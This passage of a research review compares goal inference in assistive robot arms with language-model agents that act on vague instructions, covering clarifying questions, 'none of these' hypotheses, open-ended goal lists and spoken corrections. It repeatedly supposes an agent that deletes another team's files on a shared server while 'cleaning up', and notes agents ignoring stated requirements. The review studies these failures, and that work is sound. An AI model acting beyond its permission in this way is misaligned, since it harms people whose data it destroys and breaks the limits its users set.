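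It is less clear that the models learned about the person. Xu and colleagues repeated the test on three models with transcripts from other users. GPT-5.5 solved 2.3% of problems in its first reply without transcripts, 29.0% with other people's and 31.0% with the user's own. Nearly all of its gain therefore came from something general, such as seeing how these conversations usually go. GLM-5.2, an open model, rose from 18.7% to 34.7% with other people's transcripts and 46.7% with the user's own, so personal habits accounted for 12 points of its 28-point gain.

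Real users are also less consistent than simulated users with fixed habits, and a habit is poor evidence of permission. For example, a developer may have let an agent empty a project folder every month without meaning to let it delete anything from a shared server.

### What asking recovers

When neither the project nor past sessions contain the answer, the agent can ask. The models that Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested almost never asked unless prompted to. Claude Sonnet 4 asked no questions on 44% of the shortened reports when told that it could ask if anything was unclear. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when told that questions were critical to success. When required to ask questions, every model solved significantly more problems than with the shortened report alone, and Sonnet 4's success rate reached 89% of its rate with the full report.

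Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for a range of simulated users. These users left the most unsaid when they wanted information, and on those tasks OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%. An agent that can infer the answer doesn't need to ask. But of the models' 609 questions, only 24% were about a requirement the user had omitted, while 53% were about one the user had already stated. This suggests that the models often fail to identify which information is missing.

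Pu and colleagues measured how much an agent's success rate rose per question it asked. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 runs and its success rate rose from 39% to 71%, or 0.17 percentage points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points but asked far more often, so its gain per question was only 0.07 points. An agent that rarely asks can score well on this measure while improving little overall. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest figure on the office tasks, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of runs and its success rate rose by less than 5 points.

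The experiment also varied what Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told about the user's time. When the prompt described a user who was waiting to answer, the model asked 266 questions, and the share of intermediate goals it reached rose by 25.6 points. When the prompt described a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure, it asked 124 questions, and the share rose by 16.7 points. The additional 142 questions added about 0.06 points each on average, less than half as much as the first 124. The model also asked less when the missing detail didn't matter, so it could distinguish, to some extent, important gaps from unimportant ones. Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on how much an interruption burdens the user, which this experiment did not measure.

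How an agent asks also matters. Li and colleagues tested eleven agents in longer conversations, all with instructions that encouraged questions. GPT-5-Coder uncovered 95% of the missing premises in an average of 1.5 turns, while Qwen2.5-Coder uncovered 64% in 2.4 turns. GPT-5-Coder tended to put several questions in one message, whereas Qwen2.5-Coder often asked one, waited for the reply and only then identified something else it needed. A developer who is reading email would be interrupted several times instead of once.

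*CONTRA* (2026) proposes a way to tell whether a question is necessary, which is to generate programs under different possible answers, run them, and compare their behaviour. This suits questions about the standard of success, because the answers usually change what the program does. It would probably work less well for questions about permission, because an allowed and a forbidden way of doing the job can produce the same program.

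Asking also helped least with permission in the experiment by Huang and colleagues. An agent that doesn't know a rule exists has little reason to ask about it. The researchers estimated the benefit of asking without answering the agents' questions. They replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result on the complete instruction. On this estimate, success rises from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal is missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when constraints are missing.

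### When the user has no answer ready

Nearly all of these results depend on a simulated user who knows exactly what the task requires. In the experiments by Pu et al. and Vijayvargiya et al., this user was a language model with access to the full instruction. In *SWE-Clar* (2026), a simulated client answers from the complete requirements, and another agent checks each reply before the coding agent receives it. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user's prompt includes the sentence "You know what you meant."

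A developer who has only noticed a messy folder may not know whether the files should be deleted or just moved, and when asked may give a quick answer they later regret. Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated user may be more cooperative than real people.

*PersonaCUABench* suggests that unreliable answers may lower an agent's score. Of its simulated users' replies, 78% added details that were absent from the task and 9% contradicted it. Cases with a contradictory reply scored 0.14 on average, against 0.29 for the others. Harder cases may have prompted more questions, and so more chances for a contradictory reply, which could explain some of this gap. The unreliable replies are also partly a defect of the simulation, though real users contradict themselves too.

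The figures therefore probably overstate how much asking recovers when people haven't made up their minds. But a real user can also help in ways a simulated one can't. Pu and colleagues' simulated user answered only questions about the deleted details, whereas a developer might mention, without being asked, that another team uses the sample orders. And a question such as "Delete or archive?" can help even someone with no answer ready, because they learn from it that there is a choice.

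### Which ambiguity language removes

In the feeding task, the designers had made most of the decisions before the user touched the joystick. Success meant getting the fork onto the right bite, and the arm could do little else. The main uncertainty left was which object the user meant, which a language-model agent can usually work out from a name or a search.

But a person can ask an agent for almost anything, so nobody has settled in advance what the instruction leaves unsaid. "Clean up" has no fixed standard of success, whereas spearing a bite does. Agents can recover part of this standard from context or by asking, and the rest stays uncertain, much as it does in robotics, because several goals fit the evidence. Limits of permission are harder still. The arm's limits came with its hardware and its task, whereas an agent with access to a shared server can delete files there unless somebody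 has restricted its access or told it not to. The developer could have typed "archive them, and only touch this project", but would first have had to realize that the agent might do otherwise.

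## Fixed lists of goals and open-ended goals

When an assistive arm's list of candidate goals lacks the one the user wants, the arm can assign nearly all the probability to a wrong one. Roboticists have tried several ways to make the list less rigid, and in some recent systems a language model proposes the goals. Their results help us judge whether a language-model agent, which starts without a list, avoids this failure.

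### How a missing goal becomes a confident mistake

Take again the user who wants to wipe the table when the arm's list holds only a cup and a plate. Neither goal explains the wiping motion well. Say that each movement has a probability of 0.2 if the user wants the cup and 0.1 if the user wants the plate. If both goals are equally likely at first, Bayes' rule gives, after five movements,

P(cup) = 0.2⁵ / (0.2⁵ + 0.1⁵) = 32/33 ≈ 97%

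The calculation doesn't account for how improbable the movements were. A user who wanted the cup would produce this sequence with a probability of only 0.00032, but the probabilities on the list must add up to one, so only the ratio between the goals' likelihoods affects the result. Likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.4 per movement would also give 97%, although the cup would then explain the movements well. More evidence makes the mistake worse, and after ten movements the cup's probability is 99.9%.

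One remedy is to add a "none of these" hypothesis. We can give it a prior probability of 0.1, which leaves 0.45 for each listed goal, and assume that each movement has a probability of 0.3 if this hypothesis is true.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Prior × likelihood of five movements | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.45 | 0.000144 | 37% |
| Plate | 0.45 | 0.0000045 | 1% |
| None of these | 0.10 | 0.000243 | 62% |

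"None of these" becomes more probable than the cup at the fourth movement. Including this option also does little harm when the user's goal is on the list. If the user wants the cup and each movement has a probability of 0.6 under that goal, the cup's probability still reaches 99% after five movements.

The 0.3 is hard to choose. A designer can predict how people will steer toward a goal such as the cup, but "none of these" covers wiping, waving and everything else, so the designer has to decide how probable any movement is under it. With 0.15 instead of 0.3, "none of these" would end at about 5% and the cup at 92%, so the arm would head for the cup.

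### Noticing that nothing on the list fits

Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, avoid this choice by measuring how well each goal explains the user's steering on its own, without comparing it to the others. They start from the detour, or extra cost, in the path-based formula of Dragan and Srinivasa:

confidence in a goal = (time steps × dimensions of movement) / (2 × detour)

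The version they use adds a constant to the detour, which keeps the result finite when the detour is zero. Suppose the user has steered for ten time steps in three dimensions, with a detour of 30 for the cup and 40 for the plate. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula would give the cup a probability of more than 99.99%. The new measure gives a confidence of 0.5 for the cup and about 0.4 for the plate, which means that neither goal fits the user's path well. Under the team's arbitration rule, the robot gets no weight unless the confidence exceeds 1, so here the user keeps full control. If the detour for the cup were 3, the confidence would be 5 and the robot would get a weight of 0.8.

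The team tested the new measure on a simulated arm by following an efficient path to a goal that was missing from the list. The ordinary probability of one listed goal quickly rose to 1, while the new measure stayed low for every goal. In a study with 11 users, people who wanted a missing goal made smaller errors and pressed fewer keys with this method than with ordinary blending, and did about as well as with no help. When the goal was on the list, the method did about as well as blending. Blending produced more efficient-looking motion in one task, pouring from a cup at an unlisted place. The researchers think this happened because the arm forced users to the wrong goal, where they couldn't pour.

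When no goal on its list fits the user's steering well, the robot arm can also prompt the user for demonstrations and add a new goal. After five demonstrations of pouring, users needed significantly less effort with the arm's help than without it. However, the arm can wrongly detect a new goal, because very clumsy steering toward a listed goal may look like steering toward a new one.

A robot can also fail to detect misspecification, which means that none of its available hypotheses matches what the person wants. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studied a robot whose list contained preferences rather than objects. The robot could learn that a person cared about moving efficiently, keeping a coffee cup close to the table or keeping it away from a laptop. Twelve people guided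 the robot's arm by hand while trying to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a preference that was not on the list. The method correctly gave low confidence to every preference on the list.

Then people did the same from another starting position. Some of their paths happened to avoid the laptop too, and the method inferred with high confidence from one of these paths that the person wanted to protect the laptop. This inference was wrong, but it explained the motion as well as the correct preference would have.

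Bobu and colleagues also tested what a robot should learn from a push. When participants tried to tilt the cup upright and the robot's list contained only the cup's height above the table, an ordinary learning method treated the push as a preference about height. A method that estimated its confidence changed the robot's behaviour less, and the final behaviour was significantly closer to what participants were asked to teach. Participants noticed fewer unwanted changes with this method but didn't rate the robot significantly better at completing the task. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a push that doesn't match anything on its list still holds the cup at the wrong angle.

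For the same alarm, Zurek and colleagues propose returning control to the user, while Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working close to a person may discard the unexplained correction and carry on with its task. If the person is trying to stop the robot from doing something, only returning control lets them.

Bobu and colleagues consider their biggest limitation to be that some hypothesis may always fit, especially when the robot can consider many kinds of goals. For example, if each wrong goal independently has a 5% chance of fitting the evidence by accident, the chance that at least one fits is about 10% with two wrong goals and about 79% with thirty. Only more, and more varied, input can rule these goals out. The alarm therefore works best for short lists, which are also the most likely to be missing a goal.

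### Refreshing the list or doing without one

A robot can also build its list of goals from what it sees. *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents VOSA (vision-only shared autonomy), a system that is "zero-shot", meaning that it needs no demonstrations or training for the particular scene. A camera on the robot's wrist records colour and depth, and a standard object detector counts the objects. The software then divides the points in the depth image into that many clusters and treats the centre of each as a candidate goal. It scores each goal on how closely the user's push points toward it and how near it is, then blends the user's command with the robot's, giving the robot's a weight of at most 0.8.

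Eighteen people used a Kinova arm with VOSA, with an otherwise identical system that received its goals in advance, and without help. The three tasks varied how much the system with the fixed list knew:

| Task | What the fixed list contained | Result for VOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Moving two objects onto pedestals | All the objects, in the right places | Faster than no help, and within 10.5% of the fixed-list system's time |
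| Putting away drinks while someone unloads more | Positions that became outdated | 1.7% less time and 7.7% less joystick input than the fixed-list system, neither significant |
| Grasping an object behind two others | Only the two objects in front | Significantly less time and input than the fixed-list system |

In the grasping task, the arm with the fixed list moved back and forth between the two wrong objects while the user tried to steer it between them. One participant complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" People did significantly better with no help, and nobody preferred this system. The outdated list did much less harm, perhaps because each drink was still close to a position on the list.

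The scores in this study don't have to add up to one, but the fixed-list arm still went wrong because nearness made up 70% of the score and both wrong objects were near. Adding a "none of these" option to a set of probabilities therefore won't fix every system of this kind. The system needs a measure that falls when the user keeps steering somewhere else.

VOSA uses a camera to add objects to the list of goals as candidates for grasping. It assumes that the detector counts the objects correctly, and the places where objects could go were set in advance. The camera adds only objects to grasp, so the list would still not include wiping the table.

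Another approach drops the list of goals. *Shared Autonomy in Unprepared Environments*, an overview from the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, describes an assistant that learns only constraints that apply to any goal, such as avoiding collisions. Charles Schaff and Matthew Walter trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) to prevent crashes while changing the user's commands as little as possible. In a spacecraft simulation, the same assistant helped both people and simulated pilots land between two flags and reach a target in the air, although it had no information about either task.

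Because this assistant doesn't pull toward objects, it can't pull anyone toward the wrong one, but it also can't help someone grasp a cup beyond keeping the arm from hitting things. Training also required so many attempts that a program had to stand in for the human pilot, and some of the resulting assistants didn't suit real people. A later method learns from recordings of good behaviour, so it needs no simulated pilot or reward. It shifts the user's command toward the recorded behaviour by a limited amount. If the recordings contain nothing like the user's goal, this shift might hinder the user much as a fixed list of goals does.

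An agent could have constraints like these too. A rule against deleting anything on a shared server would protect the other team's sample orders, whatever the developer meant by "clean up the old test files". But the rule wouldn't help the agent decide between deleting and archiving.

### Goals proposed by a language model

*CASPER* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to propose goals for a wheeled robot with two arms. The model lists plausible combinations of an object in the scene and an action. A second model then picks one based on how the user has been steering. If someone carries a jar of pasta toward a cooking pot and a laptop, the pot is the more sensible guess even when the laptop is closer.

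The system queries the second model several times in parallel and offers help only if enough of the answers agree. The user then accepts or rejects the offer with a key press. In a study of 13 people without disabilities, this method succeeded on 88.9% of tasks, compared with 76.4% when people steered without help. Two older goal-inference methods did worse than no help, succeeding on only 40.3% and 45.0% of tasks, even though Casper gave them the type of action and they only had to pick the object.

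Casper can propose objects that no designer listed, but its actions come from a fixed library that includes picking things up, pouring and pressing buttons. It still can't achieve a goal that needs an action outside that library.

*Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) goes further with BALI, a system for a robot that cooks with a person. The person states a loose preference, such as "I want something sweet and healthy", and starts working. At each step, a language model proposes possible dishes and scores how well each fits the preferences and the actions so far. It drops dishes that the evidence no longer supports and adds new ones. The robot plans a few steps ahead, favours actions that suit the likely dishes, and sometimes asks a question.

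The team ran 967 simulated sessions in which a person made one of 30 recipes. In the open condition, BALI didn't have the recipes and had to propose dishes itself. In the closed condition, it received all 30. Another version also received many ways of preparing each recipe. The table shows the average number of unnecessary steps, how often the correct dish was BALI's first guess, and how often it was among the first three.

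| What BALI received | Questions allowed | Extra steps | First guess right | In first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recipes | No | 4.90 | 57.5% | 98.1% |
| No recipes | Yes | 4.10 | 75.2% | 98.8% |
| 30 recipes | No | 1.92 | 62.5% | 88.9% |
| 30 recipes | Yes | 1.64 | 64.0% | 90.3% |
| 30 recipes and ways to prepare them | No | 0.12 | 68.4% | 93.9% |
| 30 recipes and ways to prepare them | Yes | 0 | 95.0% | 98.0% |

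In the open condition, BALI improved to 3.12 extra steps when it used a larger language model and questions. It also did much better there than the alternatives. A language model that simply picked the robot's next action took 11 to 13 extra steps, depending on its size, and a method that considered only the person's actions took about 12.

When the robot asked no questions, not having the recipes led to about three extra steps in sessions that averaged 23. Yet the first three guesses included the correct dish more often in the open condition. This may be because a freely worded guess such as "fruit parfait" is easier to count as correct than a choice among several similar recipes. But naming the dish didn't ensure that the robot took the right steps toward it.

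The experiment also gives little evidence about missing goals, because the fixed list always contained the right recipe. It measures how much worse an open list performs when the fixed list is complete. A test of the missing-goal failure would remove the right recipe from the 30 and compare the two conditions again. The 30 recipes were also pastas, stews, salads, oatmeals, smoothies and parfaits, which a language model is likely to think of.

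BALI's proposals build on a method from *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025). An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a machine both work toward the person's goal, which only the person knows. Ma and colleagues extend this model to an unknown number of goals that can change during the conversation. A shopper might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve people and then add "don't buy dairy".

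In their method, called GOOD, a language model proposes sets of goals from the conversation and then judges pairs of sets. When it finds one set more likely, that set gains two points for winning and the other two for losing. If both seem likely, each gains one winning point, and if neither does, each gains one losing point. The method then estimates

expected win rate = (winning points + 1) / (winning points + losing points + 2)

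It acts on a set only if this rate is at least 85% and the estimate is precise enough. Three wins in a row are enough, since they give an estimate of 7/8, or 87.5%. After a single loss, a set needs eight wins to qualify.

The team compared GOOD with an agent that used the same language model and the full conversation but kept no list of goals. Both agents helped simulated users who had detailed preferences, in a grocery shop and a simulated home. The scores below are percentages from a language-model judge. GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini are OpenAI models from 2025.

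| Setting and model | No list of goals | GOOD with win rates | GOOD with simple prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries, GPT-4.1-mini | 75.5 | 80.4 | 84.1 |
| Groceries, o4-mini | 78.3 | 82.7 | 78.3 |
| Home robot, GPT-4.1-mini | 31.5 | 66.4 | 54.0 |
| Home robot, o4-mini | 44.6 | 69.2 | 66.8 |

Simple prompting, which asks the model directly which set is most likely, took 43 minutes per grocery task with o4-mini instead of under 4, and the results were no better. Human judges rated a subset of the GPT-4.1-mini runs and also preferred GOOD with win rates, but they saw a smaller improvement on the home tasks than the language-model judge did. The human judges gave it 63.5% and the agent without a list 43.8%, while the language model gave them 75.9% and 29.1% on the same subset.

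An explicit list seems to help a language model act on what a person has said. This may matter for stronger models too, because in about a third of the failures in the coding tests by Raghavendra and colleagues, the agent forgot stated requirements. However, in the study by Ma and colleagues, the agent without a list could also pursue any goal, so the results support writing goals down but don't show that the method finds goals the other agent would miss.

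### What an open list changes

There is a good case that an open list fixes the failure for ordinary goals. A language model that sees a cloth can suggest wiping the table even if no designer listed that goal. BALI and GOOD also keep adding goals as evidence arrives, so a goal missed early can be added later. Language-model agents aren't limited to a fixed list either. For example, nobody had to tell the agent in the export task that moving an export to a background job was a possible repair.

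The case is weaker for unusual goals. At any moment, the model has proposed only some of the possibilities, and the 97% calculation applies to those as much as to a designer's list. Suppose the agent considers a longer time limit, smaller batches and a background job, but the slow exports come from customers whose own software collects the file every night. Preparing the file in advance might suit them best. If the model never proposes this, comparing the other three more carefully won't help. A designer who knew these customers might have listed it. Ma and colleagues note that language-model agents struggle with uncommon or user-specific requirements, which rarely appear in their training data.

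An open list can also contain goals that nobody has. As far as the agent can tell, a developer who wants old test files cleaned up might want faster tests, a smaller codebase or fewer false alarms. Each goal would justify deleting something different, and the more goals a model can come up with, the more likely it is that a wrong one fits the request. In one of BALI's three trials with a physical robot, a participant asked for "something quick" and started a smoothie. The robot correctly expected a fruit-based recipe but began blending before they had fetched everything. If a robot can make this mistake after correctly guessing the kind of dish, an agent acting on an invented goal could stray much further from what the user wants.

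Confidence is also harder to interpret when the goals are generated. With a fixed list, 97% for the cup means the probability that the user wants the cup, given that they want something on the list. Generated goals can overlap or repeat each other. If a model lists "delete the old files", "remove unused tests" and "archive the old files" and gives each the same probability, deletion gets two thirds because it appears twice.

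The systems described here use other measures, each with its own weakness. Casper counts how often repeated answers agree, but the answers all come from the same proposals and may share the same mistake. BALI relies on a language model's scores, which Ghose and colleagues call variable and opaque. GOOD's win rate mainly compares a set of goals with rival sets, so the best of several bad sets could win. Its rule for pairs in which neither set seems likely works a little like a "none of these" option, if the model recognizes such pairs.

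An open-ended list seems to fix the designer's omissions, as long as a language model would think of the missing goal. But the model can also leave out goals, and its omissions are harder to find because no one can inspect the list before the system runs. The best protection available in robotics is to both propose goals and check their fit, as the robot arm built by Fu and colleagues does.

That check depends on the person continuing to steer. Each push of the joystick gives the arm evidence about the person's goal, and enough pushes toward the table will show that the goal is probably neither the cup nor the plate. A coding agent has to rule out many more possible goals with far less input from its user.

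## Robots that take instructions in words

A robot that takes instructions in words gets much the same input as a language-model agent, but it has a body and usually moves slowly enough for a person in the room to interrupt it. If a failure disappears once users can speak to the robot, the weak joystick signal probably caused it, and language-model agents should mostly be free of it too. If the failure persists, taking instructions in words isn't enough to prevent it in agents either.

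### An ambiguous request and a few moves

If a person carrying boxes asks someone to get "the door", the direction they are walking usually shows which door they mean. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, built an assistant called CLIPS that combines what a person says with what they do. They tested it mainly on a grid puzzle in which a person wants one of four coloured gems. Locked doors block many of the gems, each door needs a key of the same colour, and the assistant can fetch keys or unlock doors.

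CLIPS receives the person's moves so far and one instruction, such as a request for "the red key" when there are three red keys. For each gem the person might want, a planner works out how the person and the assistant could reach it together. CLIPS then calculates how probable the person's moves would be under that plan, and uses a language model to score how likely someone would be to express a few steps of the plan in the words of the instruction. The probability that the person wants that gem is proportional to the product of these two probabilities.

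Suppose the person wants one of three gems. The probability of their instruction is 0.5 if they want the yellow gem, 0.5 if they want the blue and 0.05 if they want the green. The probabilities of their moves are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, in the same order. Based on the instruction alone, yellow and blue each have a 48% chance of being the gem they want. Based on the moves alone, blue and green each have a 43% chance. Combining the instruction and the moves raises the chance of blue to 70%.

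CLIPS ignores the assistant's own actions when it infers what the person wants. Otherwise, an assistant that had not moved yet could treat its own stillness as evidence that the person wants a gem they can reach without help. A robot arm makes a similar mistake if it treats its own motion as evidence of what the person wants.

CLIPS chooses actions using hindsight optimization. In one puzzle with two red doors, the person asked the assistant to unlock a red door, and it picked the one that led to two of the possible gems. In another, the person asked for one red key but needed two to reach the red gem, so the assistant fetched both.

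The table compares CLIPS with versions that used only one kind of evidence, on 30 puzzles and 25 problems in a simulated household.

| Evidence | Probability of the right gem | Probability of the right household goal | Extra steps in the puzzle, compared with CLIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and moves | 74% | 63% | – |
| Words only | 55% | 37% | 26% |
| Moves only | 31% | 25% | 68% |

An assistant that took the instruction literally and satisfied it in the quickest way needed 55% more steps than CLIPS. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave the right gem a probability of 29%, barely better than guessing, though this is weak evidence about current models. The team also asked 100 people to judge the puzzles. On average they gave the right gem a probability of 67%, and their judgments closely matched those of CLIPS.

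However, no real people worked with the assistant. The researchers wrote the moves and instructions, many of them deliberately ambiguous, and a simulated person finished each task. Real people plan less neatly. CLIPS also can't ask questions, and it evaluates every possible goal in turn, which would be impossible in a coding project.

A developer who types "Clean up the old test files" and then leaves gives the agent only those words to work from. If the developer had spent the morning replacing the sample orders, that would suggest which files they meant, but the agent can use this evidence only if it has access to that work.

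### Correcting an arm in words

Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, used language for corrections as well as for the opening instruction. With their system, LILAC, a user tells a robot arm to put a book on a shelf and then steers with a two-axis joystick. The instruction doesn't set the arm in motion. It changes what the joystick does:

hand movement = (push along axis 1) × b₁ + (push along axis 2) × b₂

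Here b₁ and b₂ are directions in the hand's six degrees of freedom. A small neural network computes them from the phrase and the current scene, so the user selects a kind of movement with the phrase and controls how much of it occurs with the joystick. At first, pushing the stick down may bring the hand to the book. Once the hand holds the book, pushing up and left may bring it to the shelf. If the book arrives at the wrong angle, the user says, "tilt down a little bit". GPT-3 classifies this as a phrase that doesn't depend on the objects in the scene, the network computes new directions, and pushing left now rotates the hand. Pressing a button cancels the correction.

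In *No, to the Right*, twelve students each tried three of five desk tasks, such as opening a drawer or watering a plant (with marbles instead of water). They compared LILAC with two alternatives: the same kind of steering without corrections, and an arm that carried out the instruction by itself. LILAC succeeded significantly more often than both at grasping the object, moving it and finishing the task, and users rated it significantly higher on six of seven questions. The autonomous arm knocked over the plant's cup in one trial. But that arm had learned all five tasks from only 50 demonstrations, far fewer than autonomous arms usually need, so a better-trained robot might need much less steering.

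The corrections also caused problems. "Rotate" could be meant from the user's point of view or the robot's. LILAC interprets each phrase without the previous ones, so it can't follow "undo that". Some participants did most of a task through corrections, moving the robot one axis at a time, roughly as they would have with an ordinary joystick.

Words alone seem poorly suited to continuous steering. In *Tactile-Based Human Intent Recognition for Robot Assistive Navigation* (2025), five people guided a robot by touch, joystick or voice. Four of them found the speech recognition imperfect and said frequent commands could be tedious, especially for large turns. In *Assistron* (2026), Song, Fu and colleagues use speech for only part of the job. A spoken command sends the arm toward an object, and the system asks the user to step in just before contact, a stage where the robot's model tends to fail.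 The researchers report more success than with full autonomy and less effort than with ordinary remote control.

A robot arm that takes spoken corrections can still resist them. In the feeding task, saying "left a bit" would have been as useless as nudging the joystick if the software had treated it as evidence about which bite the user wanted. LILAC avoids this because a correction directly changes how the hand moves. A coding agent can also receive a clear correction and fail to change the part of its work that was wrong.

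### Negotiating who does what

A robot that can't do a whole task has to get a person to do the rest. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents MICoBot, a system in which a wheeled robot and a person discuss who does each step. Pouring a package into a bowl, for example, takes five steps, and the robot can do all of them except cutting the package open. Either side can propose a division of the work, and either can refuse.

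The person speaks through a headset. GPT-4o turns remarks about who should do what into constraints on the plan, and a language model estimates from the conversation how likely the person is to agree to help. The software then goes through every way of dividing the remaining steps and picks the one with the lowest total cost:

cost of a step for the robot = expected time, including failed attempts

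cost of a step for the person = 10 × expected time / probability that they agree

The factor of 10 makes a second of the person's time count as much as ten seconds of the robot's. If fetching a bowl takes a person 6 seconds and they have an 80% chance of agreeing, asking them counts as 75 seconds of robot time. The robot therefore asks for help if it expects to need 100 seconds to fetch the bowl itself, but not if it expects to need 60. In one session, two refusals lowered the estimated chance of agreement to 5%, at which the same request would count as 1,200 seconds. The robot then explained that it couldn't use scissors, the person agreed to the next two requests, and the estimate rose to 80%.

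Eighteen people, six for each of three tasks, worked once with MICoBot and once with a language model that divided the steps directly. They sat on a couch and could do their own work meanwhile, so they resembled the developer reading email more than joystick users do.

| | MICoBot | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 61% | 0% |
| Steps done by the person | 39% | 10% |
| Participants who preferred it | 83% | 17% |

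The language model failed mainly because it gave the robot steps the robot couldn't do. Unlike the language model, MICoBot had estimates of the robot's abilities from simulation, so much of its advantage may have little to do with conversation. A test with a simulated person isolates the effect of conversation better. MICoBot succeeded in 51 of 80 trials when either side could start a conversation, in 46 when only the robot could, and in 4 when only the person could. The robot's ability to ask for help therefore mattered much more than the person's ability to speak first.

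Negotiation also puts pressure on people. Participants initially accepted 52% of the robot's requests, and 94% after further discussion. When no division of the steps satisfies everything the person has asked for, the planner drops their most recent request. This makes sense if they have told the robot to use scissors it can't use, but it means the planner can drop a wish the person stated clearly.

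MICoBot also assumes a fixed list of steps. One participant wanted the tissue paper in a gift box to lie flatter and offered to fix it if the robot held the toy car. The list had no such step, and the robot replied by asking for help with the lid. The participant repeated the offer, the robot moved on to the ribbons, and the participant gave up. The request was clear, so a richer signal would not have helped.

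### Speaking to an assistive arm

According to *Hearing It Right, Doing It Safely*, early voice interfaces for assistive arms accepted only fixed words and simple commands. Language models let people phrase requests freely, but the robot often still has a fixed list of functions. *VoicePilot* (2024) used GPT-3.5 to turn speech into short programs for a feeding robot. The programs could scoop from a bowl, scrape it down, bring the spoon to the user's mouth, and adjust settings such as speed and scoop size. A user can ask this robot to wipe the table, but no combination of these functions will do that.

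A system can at least detect such a mismatch. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) puts fixed rules between a language model and a robot arm on a wheelchair. The model turns speech into a structured request, for example with "cup" as the object and "mouth" as the destination. The rules reject any request for which the arm has no trained movement, and if the user says "Bring that", the system asks which object they mean. This works much like a "none of these" option, unless the language model first turns an unsupported request into a supported one.

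The system handled 55 of 60 spoken commands correctly, including 20 that were ambiguous or not meant for the robot, and completed 16 of 20 deliveries. But Xiao spoke all 60 commands, and nobody who uses a wheelchair has tested the system yet.

The arm stopped on all 20 stop commands, with a median delay of 0.21 seconds, because a detector on the device sends "stop" to the arm without waiting for the language model. In *VoicePilot*, the language model had to process every command, including "stop", and ordinary commands took a few seconds. At 20 cm per second, an arm travels about 4 cm in 0.21 seconds and 60 cm in three seconds.

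Eleven older adults, none of them disabled, tried *VoicePilot* and gave a median rating of 7 out of 7 for feeling in control. But only six got the robot to deliver a scoop quickly on the first attempt, and *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) lists delays and unintended behaviour after ambiguous commands among the system's problems. People may feel in control of a robot that often needs a second try, as long as they decide when it acts. The *VoicePilot* study didn't compare speech with buttons or a joystick, so we can't tell how much speech contributed to that feeling.

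An older study by Ka, Chung and colleagues, *Assistive Robotic Manipulation Performance Evaluation between Manual and Semi-Autonomous Control*, compared voice with manual control. Five people without disabilities steered an arm that stopped whenever its camera detected an object within range. The arm then read out options, such as switching a light on or off, waited for a spoken choice and carried it out. This was significantly faster than manual control for turning a knob, picking up a ball and grasping a bottle, but not for simpler tasks such as pressing an elevator button. The harder tasks normally require frequent mode switches, which the spoken choice made unnecessary.

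Workload ratings didn't differ significantly, but with five people the study could have detected only a very large difference. It also changed two things together, since the voice-operated arm moved by itself after the user chose. The study can't show whether people mind the loss of control. That matters because, as *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* notes, users value the independence that comes from operating an arm.

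Studies with disabled participants mostly address other questions. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) collected preferences from ten adults with severe physical impairments about how fast a robot should move, how often it should notify them and how close it should come. A person remotely controlled the robot's arm, so the study didn't test what happens when a robot misunderstands a request. Six people with upper-limb limitations tried *Augmented Body Communicator* (2025), in which a language model recommends gestures for a robot arm during conversations. The results suggest it helped them express themselves, but a badly chosen gesture has different consequences from a feeding robot moving a spoon at the wrong moment.

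### What the person in the room still does

Not knowing the goal can make a robot help too late or toward the wrong object, and words probably help most with these two failures. The evidence is indirect because none of these studies compared how long users waited for the first help with and without speech. The tasks also involved few objects. When a table holds a cup and a bowl, almost any noun identifies the right one, but "the old test files" may not be enough for a language-model agent to identify the files.

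Whether words reduce over-assistance is even less certain. To test this, a study would have to keep the amount of help constant and vary only whether people could speak to the robot. Speech may reduce it by letting people refuse help, as MICoBot's users could. But speech also makes it easier to hand over whole tasks, which leaves more of the details for the robot to decide.

In the physical trials, a person was watching the robot, or at least nearby. LILAC's users saw the book arrive at the wrong angle and said so while the robot's hand was still in front of the shelf. The participant with the gift box noticed the tissue paper within moments, despite having other work to do. MICoBot's experimenter approved each physical action before the robot carried it out. By contrast, a developer who reads email while a language-model agent works sees almost none of that work before the final report.

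## Acting, hedging or asking while the goal is uncertain

An assistant that is unsure what a person wants can wait for more evidence, commit to the likeliest goal, do something that helps with several goals, or ask. In the feeding study, the predict-then-act arm mostly waited, while hindsight optimization helped with several goals at once. Language-model agents tend to commit, since most rarely ask. The best choice depends on how much evidence will arrive anyway, and on how much trouble a question or a mistake would cause.

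### Why hindsight optimization never asks

For each possible action a, the rule that Javdani and colleagues use calculates

Q(a) = Σ P(g) × [C(a, g) + V(x′, g)]

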